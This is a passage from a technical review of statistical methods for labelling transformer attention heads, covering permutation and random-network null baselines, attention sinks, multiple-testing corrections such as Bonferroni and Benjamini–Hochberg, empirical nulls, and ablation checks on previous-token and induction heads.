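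Comparison with the untrained network therefore shows that sharp attention is learned. But any trained model with sharp attention would beat this baseline, whichever tokens it attended to, so the baseline is too weak to test a claim about contacts. Vig and colleagues instead permuted each token's attention shares within every head, so that shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 might become 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

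They applied the same null to heads that seemed to specialise in one amino acid. The table gives the percentage of the highest-scoring head's attention that goes to each amino acid.

| Amino acid | Frequency in the data | Best trained head | Best head after permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 7.1 | 98.1 | 14.6 |
| Tryptophan | 1.3 | 68.1 | 3.0 |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Glutamine | 3.8 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

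For 19 of the 20 amino acids, the best trained head scored higher than the best permuted one. The exception, glutamine, shows why the choice of null matters. Its best trained head scored 7.1 percent, which differs significantly from glutamine's frequency in the data (p < 0.00001 after correcting for the number of heads), but a permuted head scored higher.

Permuted heads can exceed the background frequency partly because the table shows only the best of up to 144 heads. The permutation also keeps each share of attention within its own protein. If a head's attention is sharp mainly in glutamine-rich proteins, glutamine will receive extra attention even when the head's targets within each protein are random.

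For contacts, even this null may be too weak, because it removes a head's preference for particular distances along the sequence. If contacts are more common at some distances than at others, a head that always attends to those distances will score above the null without detecting any contacts. A stricter test would pair a head's attention in one protein with the contacts of another protein of the same length.

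Shuffling the targets is often equivalent to permuting the attention. *From Table to Cell* (2026) measures how much attention a model gives to a table's relevant cells. Its controls hold the attention fixed and randomly change which cells count as relevant, either across the whole table or only within rows or columns. The paper treats the whole-table shuffle as the strictest control, but the restricted shuffles test more specific explanations. A model that attends to the correct column but doesn't distinguish between its cells would score just as well, on average, after a shuffle within columns, because each column keeps the same number of relevant cells.

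### Random attention on short inputs

Researchers can also simulate random attention without using a trained head's attention shares. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with context sizes from 4 to 2,048 tokens. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the best induction scores were fairly high but stayed almost flat throughout training.

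Aoyama and colleagues simulated chance by drawing each token's attention shares from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the attention equally likely. Their threshold is the score that this random attention exceeds only 1 percent of the time. In the table, the thresholds for the first three contexts are theirs, and the other numbers follow from the same assumptions.

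| Context | Tokens averaged in the score | Mean random score | 1 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.014 | about 0.02 |

Short contexts inflate the score in two ways. Each token has few others to attend to, so the average share is large. The score also averages over only half the context, so one token that scores high by chance can raise it a lot. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that no induction heads had formed with the three shortest contexts, although a score of 0.3 would be strong evidence of an induction head on a 100-token input.

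But the Dirichlet distribution assumes a particular sharpness. Its shares vary about as much as those from logits with a standard deviation of 0.83, which is sharper than an untrained head at width 768 but much flatter than many trained heads. If a head puts all its attention on one randomly chosen token each time, with a context of 16, that attention will land on the induction target at least twice in eight attempts about 14 percent of the time. Landing there twice gives a score of 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.16, so the error rate for this head is about 14 percent instead of 1 percent.

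Permuting the head's own shares removes the need to guess its sharpness. The null's mean stays the same, because each of the $i$ visible tokens still receives $1/i$ on average, but its spread changes. On a single 128-token input, the previous-token score of a head that always picks one token at random has a standard deviation of 0.015, about nine times that of an untrained head at width 768. A score of 0.05 would be exceptional for the untrained head but is only one standard deviation above the mean for the head that picks one token.

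A threshold set at a fixed multiple of uniform attention doesn't account for this spread. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns a head to a class if its attention to the target tokens is at least 30 times the uniform share, which it defines as $1/(T-k)$ for $T$ tokens and $k$ targets. With one target and 16 tokens, even a head that attends only to the target can't exceed a ratio of 15, while on 1,024 tokens an attention share of 0.03 is enough to pass. The paper also reports previous-token ratios above a million, which this definition can't produce on inputs of ordinary length, so the calculation may have used a different baseline.

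### A permutation test that leaves out two tokens

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses a permutation test to find heads that attend to an instruction at the start of a prompt. The test adds up a head's attention from a chosen token near the end of the prompt to the instruction. It then permutes that token's attention shares 500 times and recomputes the sum each time. The p-value is the fraction of permuted sums at least as large as the real one, and the significance level for each head is 0.01.

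The permutation leaves out the first token in the prompt and the token doing the attending. In many heads the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and similar models. A token's attention to itself can also be large, and it doesn't show which earlier tokens the head attends to most.

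In a previous-token test, for example, suppose the tenth token gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.15 to the previous token, 0.11 to itself and 0.02 to each of the other seven.

| Shares in the permutation | Mean null share | Previous token relative to the mean | Chance of a share of at least 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.10 | 1.5 times | 2 in 10 |
| Without the first and current tokens | 0.036 | 4.1 times | 1 in 8 |

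Keeping the sink in the permutation hides most of the head's preference for the previous token. The observed score has to leave out the same two tokens as the permuted scores. Otherwise, a strong sink at the start of the instruction would make almost any head look significant. A previous-token test also has to skip the second token of the input because its previous token is the sink.

The sink isn't always the first token. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, compared attention matrices with a set of geometric shapes, including the arrowhead that a sink produces. On a quarter of the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the sink was at another token. On those passages, fewer than 2 percent of heads matched the arrowhead when the tokens were in their original order, and reordering the tokens restored the match. A permutation test should therefore locate the sink on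 each input before excluding it.

Ermakov also reports that the chosen shape's mismatch is about a tenth of its value under random permutations. That comparison favours the real heads because his algorithm searches for a good ordering, while the null uses random orderings. Running the same search on shuffled attention would be fairer.

The test for attention to an instruction has a further weakness, because an instruction is a run of neighbouring tokens and the permutation scatters their shares of attention. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a run of 10 tokens out of 100, and 4 of them fall within a 10-token instruction. Random scattering places at least 4 there only 0.8 percent of the time, so the head passes at the 0.01 level. If the whole run instead moves to a random position (wrapping around at the end), at least 4 overlap 13 percent of the time. Moving the whole run tests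 whether the head attends to the instruction in particular, whereas scattering can also pass a head that attends to any block of neighbouring tokens that happens to overlap the instruction.

### Comparing a head's output with earlier tokens

Some scores depend on what a head copies as well as where it attends. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, found that a head's output at a token tends to point in a similar direction to that token's own value vector. He argued that heads waste capacity on information the token already has, and proposed removing the aligned part of the output. But he noted that value vectors within a sequence tend to be similar, so the output could align with any token's value vector.

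Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured how much of the alignment this explains. For each token, they compared the head's output $y_i$ with the token's own value vector $v_i$, and then with the value vector $v_j$ of a randomly chosen earlier token:

$$\text{excess} = \cos(y_i, v_i) - \cos(y_i, v_j).$$

This null changes only the comparison vector and keeps the weights and attention the same. Across 5,408 heads in nine models, alignment under the null was 48 to 63 percent of the original. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine similarity was 0.340 with the token's own value vector and 0.198 with an earlier token's.

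The fraction depends on the length of the input. In GPT-2, the part specific to the token rose from 24 percent of the alignment at 64 tokens to 41 percent at 1,024, almost entirely because the null fell. The null is expected to fall because the earlier token's value vector is one of the vectors averaged in the head's output. If attention were uniform and the value vectors were unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between that vector and the output would be $1/\sqrt{i}$ at position $i$, or 0.125 at position 64 and 0.031 at position 1,024. Like the induction score, the excess is comparable between models only at the same input length.

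In three models whose heads share value vectors in groups, Basavaraj and Kumar also compared each output with a value vector from a neighbouring group. The excess became negative (−0.19 in Qwen2.5-0.5B), which shows that the alignment is specific to the group. They describe the alignment as reversing, but a negative excess doesn't establish that, because an unrelated vector would have a cosine similarity near zero and subtracting the null would make the excess negative.

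They also checked whether the effect of editing one head is measurable. They removed the aligned part of each head's output in turn and measured the change in prediction error on each half of a set of texts. They then correlated the two sets of effects across heads.

| Model | Split-half reliability of the edit's effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.53 |

The alignment was far more stable, with reliabilities above 0.99 in all three models. A weak correlation between alignment and the edit's effect in Pythia-160M could therefore come from noise in the effect, even if the two are closely related. Using both halves of the texts together raises the effect's estimated reliability from 0.42 to about 0.59, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

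Subtracting the null made alignment a worse predictor of the effect in GPT-2, where the rank correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.28, but a better one in Pythia-410M, where it rose from −0.03 to 0.25. Using a null can therefore correct what a score measures without making the score more useful for choosing heads to edit.

Permuting which value vectors the attention weights are paired with can test an explanation more directly. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) examines why the strongest direction in a head's output lines up with its attention sink. If a special value vector at the sink caused this, giving the sink another token's value vector should weaken the alignment. But in the paper's model with gated attention, the alignment rose from 0.22 to 0.51, which rules out that explanation.

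### What attention baselines and weight baselines can rule out

The next table compares the baselines on four reasons a head might have a high previous-token score without having learned to attend to the previous token.

| Alternative explanation | Untrained network | Weight shuffle | Permuted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is short | Rules it out | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| The architecture favours nearby tokens | Rules it out | Rules it out | Cannot |
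| Large weights make attention sharp | Cannot | Rules it out if the shuffle keeps the size of $M$ | Rules it out |
| The head attends to a fixed but arbitrary distance | Partly, through chance preferences in random heads | Partly, for the same reason | Cannot |

Permuted attention can fail badly as a baseline when used alone, as ALiBi shows. An untrained ALiBi head with a slope of 1/2 scores about 0.24 on 128 tokens. Permuting its attention gives scores with a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so the head is more than 30 standard deviations above its own null without any training.

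A head can also score above the permutation baseline because of a learned preference unrelated to the label. For example, a head that usually attends two places back and sometimes one place back would have a high previous-token score relative to this baseline, because permuting each token's attention shares separately destroys any consistent preference for nearby tokens. Comparing the score with the head's attention at other short distances would reveal this.

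Researchers can combine the two approaches by permuting attention in both the trained and the untrained network and comparing how far each head's score exceeds its own null. The permutation accounts for sharpness, and the untrained network accounts for the architecture. The directional fraction, the rotational share and positional capacity still need weight baselines, because they don't use attention patterns.

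## Setting a threshold for thousands of heads

To label a head from its p-value, a researcher needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how many heads they score. Suppose a researcher is looking for previous-token heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, like Llama-3-8B. If none of the 1,024 heads has learned anything relevant, about 10 would still pass a cut-off of p = 0.01 by chance. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.99^{1024}$, or 99.997 percent.

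Stricter rules limit either the chance of at least one false label (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of labels that are false (the false discovery rate).

### The Bonferroni cut-off

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable family-wise error rate by the number of heads. For a rate of 5 percent, the cut-off is

$$\frac{0.05}{1024} = 0.000049.$$

The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, so the rule works even when heads depend on one another.

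With $n$ null draws, a head's p-value can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so no head can pass the threshold until the researcher has about 20,480 draws. Each untrained network supplies one draw per head, and the number of networks needed depends on which draws the researcher compares with each trained head.

| Null for each trained head | Draws per untrained network | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All untrained heads, pooled | 1,024 | 20 |
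| Untrained heads in the same layer | 32 | 640 |
| Only the untrained head in the same place | 1 | about 20,480 |

Fitting a normal curve to a few hundred draws and reading the cut-off from its tail can set the cut-off too low if the true null has a longer upper tail. For a null with mean 0.035 and standard deviation 0.007, roughly the previous-token null at width 4,096 on one 128-token input, the normal curve puts the Bonferroni cut-off at a score of 0.062. If the true null is lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation, the correct cut-off is 0.074. At 0.062, about 1.3 null heads would pass on average, not the intended 0.05.

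Pooling takes less compute, but it assumes that every head has the same null distribution, which is clearly false for ALiBi heads. Suppose a model's heads are split equally among eight ALiBi slopes. The untrained heads with the steepest slope have the highest previous-token scores, so they make up the whole top 1 percent of the pool. At p = 0.01, a null head with the steepest slope passes about 8 percent of the time, and the other null heads almost never pass. A head with a shallow slope that has learned to give the previous token 0.20 of its attention fails, because an eighth of the pool scores about 0.24.

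The total number of errors can still be right. In this example, about 10 of 1,024 null heads would pass, as intended, but they would all have the same slope. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (Efron, 2007), a paper on testing thousands of genes at once, also points out that the individual nulls can differ as long as their average is correct. A correct average is enough to estimate how many labels are false, but not to say how far to trust the label on one head.

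### The highest score in each untrained network

A simpler way to control the family-wise error rate is to keep only the highest score from each untrained network. With 19 untrained networks, the researcher labels every trained head that scores above all 19 of these maxima. If the trained model were just another untrained network, its highest score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. The family-wise error rate is therefore 5 percent.

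This rule is closely related to the pooled Bonferroni rule. With 20 untrained networks, a head passes Bonferroni only if it outscores all 20,480 untrained heads, which is the same as outscoring all 20 maxima. So few networks are enough because the maximum-score method only has to estimate a 5 percent chance that any head in an untrained network passes, rather than a tiny p-value for one head. Because the method treats each network as a unit, it also allows for any dependence between the heads of an untrained network.

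A cut-off based on 19 networks is noisy because it depends on the single highest score. The error rate averages 5 percent over all possible sets of 19 networks, but in one set out of twenty it exceeds 14 percent. With 199 networks, the researcher can use the tenth-highest of the networks' maximum scores as the cut-off. The average error rate is still 5 percent, but its standard deviation falls from 4.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

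Differences between heads' null distributions are also a problem here. In an ALiBi model, the maximum almost always comes from a head with the steepest slope, and the other heads' scores must exceed it to pass the threshold. Converting each score to a z-score before taking the maximum, using the mean and standard deviation for heads with the same slope, corrects for this.

### Controlling the share of false labels

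A researcher who wants a list of previous-token heads to study further can usually accept a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(N)}$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. The $k$ heads with the smallest p-values get the label.

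Multiplying both sides by $N/k$ makes the reasoning easier to follow. At a cut-off of $p$, at most about $Np$ null heads should pass. If $k$ heads pass, the false share is roughly $Np/k$, and the procedure takes the longest list for which this share is at most $q$. The table shows this calculation for invented results for the 1,024 heads.

| p-value cut-off | Heads that pass | Null heads expected to pass | Estimated false share |
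|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000049 (Bonferroni) | 22 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 40 | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| 0.0022 | 47 | 2.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.003 | 51 | 3.1 | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 62 | 10.2 | 17% |

With $q$ = 5 percent, the procedure labels 47 heads, more than twice as many as Bonferroni. It also needs fewer draws to estimate the p-values near its cut-off. In a pool of 20,480 draws, a p-value of 0.0022 corresponds to about 45 draws, which gives a sampling error of around 15 percent, whereas the Bonferroni cut-off depends on the single highest draw.

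If every head is null, any label is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false label. *Comment* (2008), a response to another of Efron's papers, formally defines the false share as zero when nothing is labeled. A researcher can therefore check the whole procedure on untrained networks that were not used to build the null. At $q$ = 5 percent, the procedure should label no heads in about 19 out of 20 of these networks.

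The 5 percent is an average over the list, and heads near the cut-off are less reliable. In the invented example, moving the cut-off from 0.003 to 0.01 adds 11 heads, of which about 7 should be null. That is about 65 percent of the added heads, compared with 17 percent of the whole list of 62. Efron calls the chance that a case with a particular score is null its local false discovery rate. In data on 6,033 genes from men with and without prostate cancer, the 25 genes at the low end of the scale had an average local rate of 10.5 percent, but the rate ranged from 1 percent for the most extreme gene to 20 percent at the cut-off. *Comment* describes a common practice of using Benjamini–Hochberg to choose the list and the local rate to judge each case on it. For attention heads, this would mean publishing a local rate beside each label.

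### Estimating false labels from a control

Sometimes there are no p-values, only a fixed rule and a control. The false share can then come straight from the counts. MAPS, which labels heads from their value and output weights, gave at least one label to 250 of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL and to 5 of 1,200 random matrices. If 5 of the 250 labelled heads are there by chance, the false share is

$$\frac{5}{250} = 2\%.$$

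Elhelo and Geva don't make this calculation, but their design suits it well. They tested each GPT-2 head on 18 relations and on reversed versions in which the head suppresses the related word, so each head had many chances to be labeled. They analyzed the random matrices the same way, so the count of 5 already reflects those extra chances and needs no further correction.

The estimate is imprecise, since a count of 5 is compatible with a true average from about 1.6 to 11.7, or a false share of 0.6 to 4.7 percent. For the other five models, where no random matrix received a label, the upper limit is about 3 false heads per model at 95 percent confidence.

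The estimate also assumes that random matrices pass as often as trained heads that don't implement any of the relations. Those heads may pass more often, because the random matrices had a much higher rank. If the heads passed three times as often, the false share would be 6 percent. A smaller error makes the estimate too high. If 250 heads do implement a relation, only 950 can be falsely labeled, and the expected number of false labels falls from 5 to 4.

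Even when the overall error rate is low, some types of label can be less reliable than others. In GPT-2 XL, MAPS found 71 heads for copying names and only one for turning a word into a compound, such as "hot" into "hotdog". One false label would hardly affect the first group but would make up all of the second. Elhelo and Geva set their cut-off partly by looking at random matrices, so an estimate of the error rate should use new ones. A cut-off chosen to exclude one set of random matrices will tend to look better on that set than on another.

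### Heads are not independent

A model's heads are trained together. Heads in the same layer read the same token vectors, and in some models they also share weights. Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of four heads has separate queries but the same keys. Li found that differences between these groups accounted for 55 to 79 percent of the variance among heads, so the four heads in a group tend to be alike. An untrained Llama shares keys in the same way, but a researcher who draws random heads one at a time has to use each key matrix for four heads to reproduce this.

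A design effect measures how much such similarity inflates the variance of an estimate. Li's values, for correlations across heads, ranged from 3.6 to 6.9. At those values, 1,024 heads carry as much information as 284 or 148 independent ones. Heads don't have to be very similar for this to happen. With 32 heads in each layer and an average correlation of $r$ between heads in the same layer, the design effect is

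$$1 + (32-1)\,r,$$

which reaches 6.9 when $r$ is only 0.19.

In Llama-3-8B, the partial correlation between the rotational share and the previous-token score, controlling for the directional fraction, was 0.33. Li resampled whole layers to get a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45. Treating the 1,024 heads as independent would have given about 0.27 to 0.38, an interval roughly half as wide.

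Dependence between heads affects how much the number of false labels varies more than it affects the average. If heads are independent, an average of 10 null heads pass at p = 0.01, with a standard deviation of 3.2. With a design effect of 6.9, the mean is still 10 but the standard deviation rises to 8.4, so one model might have no false labels and another 25. Li estimated the design effects for correlations, so they are only a rough guide for counts. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, argues that false discovery rates stay relatively unbiased under correlation because they are ratios of expected values. The estimate for any one model can still be far off.

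The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent heads and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version holds under any dependence. It divides $q$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which is 7.5 for 1,024 heads, so a target of 5 percent becomes 0.67 percent. In the invented example, the stricter version would cut the list from 47 heads to between 22 and 40.

Even a perfect method for comparing heads isn't enough to support a claim about architectures, because the unit of comparison is the model. Li compared the strongest previous-token heads in rotary and other models and got p = 0.000025 from a head-level test. Li treats this as descriptive and relies on the model-level p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. The rotary models also ranked above all the others when Li took the top 1, 3 or 10 heads from each model instead of the top 5.

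Scoring more heads in the same seven models could not lower that p-value, but testing six rotary and six other models could bring it down to 1 in 924. The models would still have to be reasonably independent, and two of Li's three rotary models belong to the Pythia family.

### When almost every head differs from the null

None of these corrections helps when the null is false for nearly every trained head, as Li's spectrum-matched null was for 141 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-410M, even the median head would pass a Bonferroni cut-off. The tests correctly show that training has changed these heads, but that isn't what the scores are meant to identify.

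Averaging a score over more inputs makes the problem worse, because it reduces the score's random variation and so makes smaller effects significant. If chance is 0.035, a trained head that gives the previous token 0.04 of its attention will exceed the null by any number of standard deviations, given enough inputs.

Requiring a minimum effect avoids this. A researcher might decide that a previous-token head has to give the previous token at least 0.3 of its attention on average, and then test whether a given head's true average is above 0.3. More data make the test more accurate but don't lower the threshold. The value 0.3 is a judgement about what the label should mean, and it can't be derived from a null distribution.

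Another option is to compare each head with ordinary trained heads. Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), developed this approach for studies with hundreds or thousands of tests. It assumes that most cases are uninteresting and estimates the null from the central peak of their scores. If $f(z)$ is a smooth curve fitted to the histogram of z-scores, the centre and width of this empirical null are

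$$\delta_0=\arg\max_z f(z),\qquad \sigma_0=\left[-\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\log f(z)\right]^{-1/2}_{z=\delta_0}.$$

The first expression gives the peak of the curve. The second measures how sharply the curve bends there, which gives the standard deviation if the curve is normal.

Efron's example used data from 1,391 HIV patients to test whether each of 6 drugs was linked to mutations at each of 74 places in the virus's genome, 444 tests in all. In theory, the null z-scores should have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the central peak had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Correcting for this seemingly small difference reduced the number of cases with a local false discovery rate below 10 percent from 53 to 35, and raised the estimated rate at a z-score of −3 from 10 to 61 percent.

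Efron also shuffled the data and got a null with a standard deviation of 0.965. This was narrower than the empirical null because shuffling removed differences between patients, such as age and earlier treatment, that had widened the real distribution. Shuffling weights has the same limitation, because it can show what a head would score without its trained arrangement, but not how much scores vary among trained heads with other functions.

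In the 1,024-head example, suppose the z-scores relative to untrained heads have a central peak at 4 with a width of 6. With a null mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.007, the peak corresponds to a previous-token score of 0.063.

| Previous-token score | Standard deviations above untrained heads | Standard deviations above ordinary trained heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.119 | 12 | 1.3 |
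| 0.315 | 40 | 6 |

All three heads would pass the Bonferroni cut-off against untrained heads. Only the last stands out from the other trained heads.

An empirical null would also place the previous-token heads of Pythia-410M clearly on the high side of Li's rotational share, whereas the random null fails to do so for some of them. But their scores still wouldn't be high enough to identify them. The five strongest have a median rank of 0.89, which in a normal distribution is only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, below the Bonferroni cut-off of 3.65 for 384 heads.

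Among other conditions, the method requires interesting cases to be rare. Efron assumes that they make up no more than about 10 percent of the total, in which case they can widen the central peak by at most 4 percent. Attention sinks would break this assumption. If 98 percent of heads give most attention to the first token, an empirical null for that score would treat sinks as normal, and the few heads without one would stand out.

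Efron's method assumes a normal null, according to *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025). Previous-token scores have a long upper tail, so researchers should at least transform them before fitting a normal curve to the peak. The paper also describes dependence between tests as a hard, unsolved problem.

*Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that small errors in fitting the null can have large effects. In *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023), Benjamini–Hochberg at $q$ = 20 percent found between 102 and 240 significant results in the same protein data, depending on how the null was fitted. The paper checks each null by looking at whether the p-values between 0.5 and 0.99 are spread evenly. They should be if the null is right, because few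 real effects should fall in that range. The same check would take a few minutes for attention heads.

That paper also fits nulls to negative controls, which are cases known in advance to have no effect. For the induction score, a trained model's first-layer heads could serve as negative controls, because they can't be induction heads. Unlike the heads in the usual untrained baseline, they have been trained. But the example model has only 32 of them, so counting alone can't give a p-value below 1/33, and they may differ from later heads in other ways. Efron's *Rejoinder* warns that the right set of cases to test together isn't always every case the investigator has collected.

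### Thresholds that researchers use

Most published labels use simpler rules. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, combined two fixed cut-offs with an elbow to find induction heads. (This group is separate from the other authors named Li above.) They computed induction scores on 50 random tokens followed by a copy, then sorted the heads by score. The elbow is the point where the sorted curve bends most, which they located by drawing a straight line between the ends of the curve and finding the point farthest from it. The number of heads they labelled was

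$$K=\max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},K_{0.1}),\,K_{0.3}\big),$$

where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3.

Suppose 60 of 1,024 heads score above 0.1 and 35 of those score above 0.3. If the elbow comes at rank 80, the rule labels only the 60 heads above 0.1. If it comes at rank 20, the rule still labels all 35 heads above 0.3. Using the elbow alone would label some heads in any model, even an untrained one, because every curve has a point farthest from the line. The minimum score of 0.1 prevents this. The chance score on these inputs is about 0.014, so 0.1 is seven times chance and 0.3 is more than twenty times chance. But on a repeated sequence of 7 tokens, the chance score would be 0.1.

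The elbow can also make counts change sharply. Among six versions of Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, the rule found 49 to 61 induction heads in five and only 15 in the one trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Since the rule always keeps heads that score above 0.3, at most 15 heads in the SQuAD version scored above that. The counts alone don't show whether many heads' scores fell or the elbow moved, but reporting $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ separately would.

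Aoyama and colleagues used simulated attention to set a threshold for short contexts. This kind of threshold has a known error rate, but a rate of 1 percent per head is too lenient when selecting the highest-scoring head from many. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a fixed multiple of uniform attention, which has no stated error rate.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to label heads statistically in *The heads hypothesis*. They studied BERT, a model in which tokens can attend in both directions, and looked for heads with roles such as attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related words or to the special tokens that mark sentence boundaries. They scored a head for a role by dividing its average attention to the relevant tokens by its average attention to all tokens, so a random head should score about 1. For each head and role, they tested whether the average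 score over 1,000 texts was above 3.

This is a test of a minimum effect. The threshold of 3 was the first whole number above 2.8, the average score across all heads and roles. Pande and colleagues wanted to avoid labels that rest on a few unusual texts, and they show a head whose average passed 3 but whose scores varied too much to pass the test. Nearly all their results were clear-cut, with only 1.8 percent of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

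They describe no correction for multiple tests, although 144 heads and four roles make 576 tests for each dataset. The correction would have mattered little. If a head's score has a standard deviation of 3 from text to text, its average over 1,000 texts must reach 3.16 to exceed the minimum effect of 3 at p = 0.05, or 3.36 with a Bonferroni correction. Changing the minimum effect to 2 or 4 would move the cut-off much further.

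How strict the minimum is also depends on the input. The role for nearby tokens covers five positions, so in a 15-token sentence a head that attends only to those positions still scores only 3. The minimum came from the average trained head, so it would be higher for a model with more specialised heads. On average across four datasets, 73 percent of BERT's heads qualified for the boundary-token role, and only 9 percent had no role. Because so many heads had roles, an empirical null would have been a poor choice.

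*Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) counts positional heads with a score that includes a random baseline. The score is the change in a head's average attention matrix when all positions shift by the same amount, divided by the change for a random matrix. A purely positional pattern scores near 0 and a random matrix scores 1. Thornton labels heads below 0.5 positional and heads above 0.9 content-based.

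| Model | Heads | Positional heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 7 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1,024 | 2 |

The baseline gives a scale for the scores but not an error rate, because Thornton doesn't report how often a random matrix scores below 0.5. The paper does measure how much the count depends on the texts. For GPT-2 small, five sets of texts gave 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7 positional heads. One head scored between 0.13 and 0.16 every time, while two that scored 0.459 and 0.467 on the main set crossed the 0.5 threshold on others. Two borderline heads are a large share of only seven labels, so a list of scores is more useful than the count.

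Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, chose cut-offs by measuring how removing heads affected the model's accuracy. To count the heads that contribute nothing on a given input, they compared 12 scores, including the average attention to the first token and the average size of a head's output. For each score, they tried cut-offs that selected up to 30 percent of heads, set the outputs of those heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best cut-off was the one that removed the most heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

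Across 14 models, an average of 4.6 percent of heads could be removed using the first-token score, and 12.2 percent using the best of the other scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be 47 heads versus 125. The comparison slightly favors the other scores, because the second figure uses whichever of 11 scores did best in each model on the same test. But that can hardly explain a gap as large as the one in a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model, where the figures were 2 and 21 percent.

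To select 15 percent of heads in another OLMo-2 model, the researchers also needed different cut-offs for different sets of test questions.

| Test questions | Attention to first token, at least | Output size relative to layer average, at most |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

The first-token cut-off varies more than threefold across datasets, so a value chosen on one would select a very different number of heads on another. On MMLU it is so low that a head could qualify with more than 90 percent of its attention on other tokens. The output-size cut-off hardly changes. Dividing by the layer average probably helps, because it compares each head with trained heads that receive the same inputs.

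## Whether heads that pass the baseline do what their label says

A head whose previous-token score is far above every null does attend to the previous token. The score can't show whether any later head uses what this one copies, so it can't confirm that the head supplies the information induction heads need, as the label often implies. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing all or part of the head and measuring what the model can no longer do. For labels that come from the weights alone, they can also run the model and check whether the chosen heads attend to the positions their labels imply.

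### Removing the directional part of a head

In a rotary model, each pair of coordinates contributes to the score of a token $\Delta$ places back. The contribution has the form

$$r\cos(\omega\Delta-\varphi)=r\cos\varphi\,\cos\omega\Delta+r\sin\varphi\,\sin\omega\Delta,$$

where $\omega$ is the pair's rotation speed, and $r$ and $\varphi$ depend on the query and the key. The cosine term has the same value one place back and one place ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. Li deleted the sine terms from one head at a time and measured how well the model still predicted repeated random tokens.

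For example, before the deletion, a single pair with $r=\omega=\varphi=1$ gives the current token 0.54, the previous token 1.00 and the one before that 0.54. After the deletion, the values are 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the highest value moves from the previous token to the current one.

In each of three rotary models, the head whose alteration did the most damage was among the two with the highest previous-token scores.

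| Model | Most damaging head | Rank by previous-token score | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

If previous-token scores were unrelated to the damage, three matches this close would happen by chance less than once in 70 million tries. In Pythia-410M, the change in loss means the typical probability of the correct token fell from 59 to 11 percent. The altered model can still do much of the task, since guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of nearly 11. Li therefore overstates the effect by describing it as destroying induction.

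Most high-scoring heads failed this test. Other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 had effects close to zero, and between 92 and 99 percent of all heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. These high-scoring heads would have passed a null baseline as easily as head 5.2, because they do attend to the previous token.

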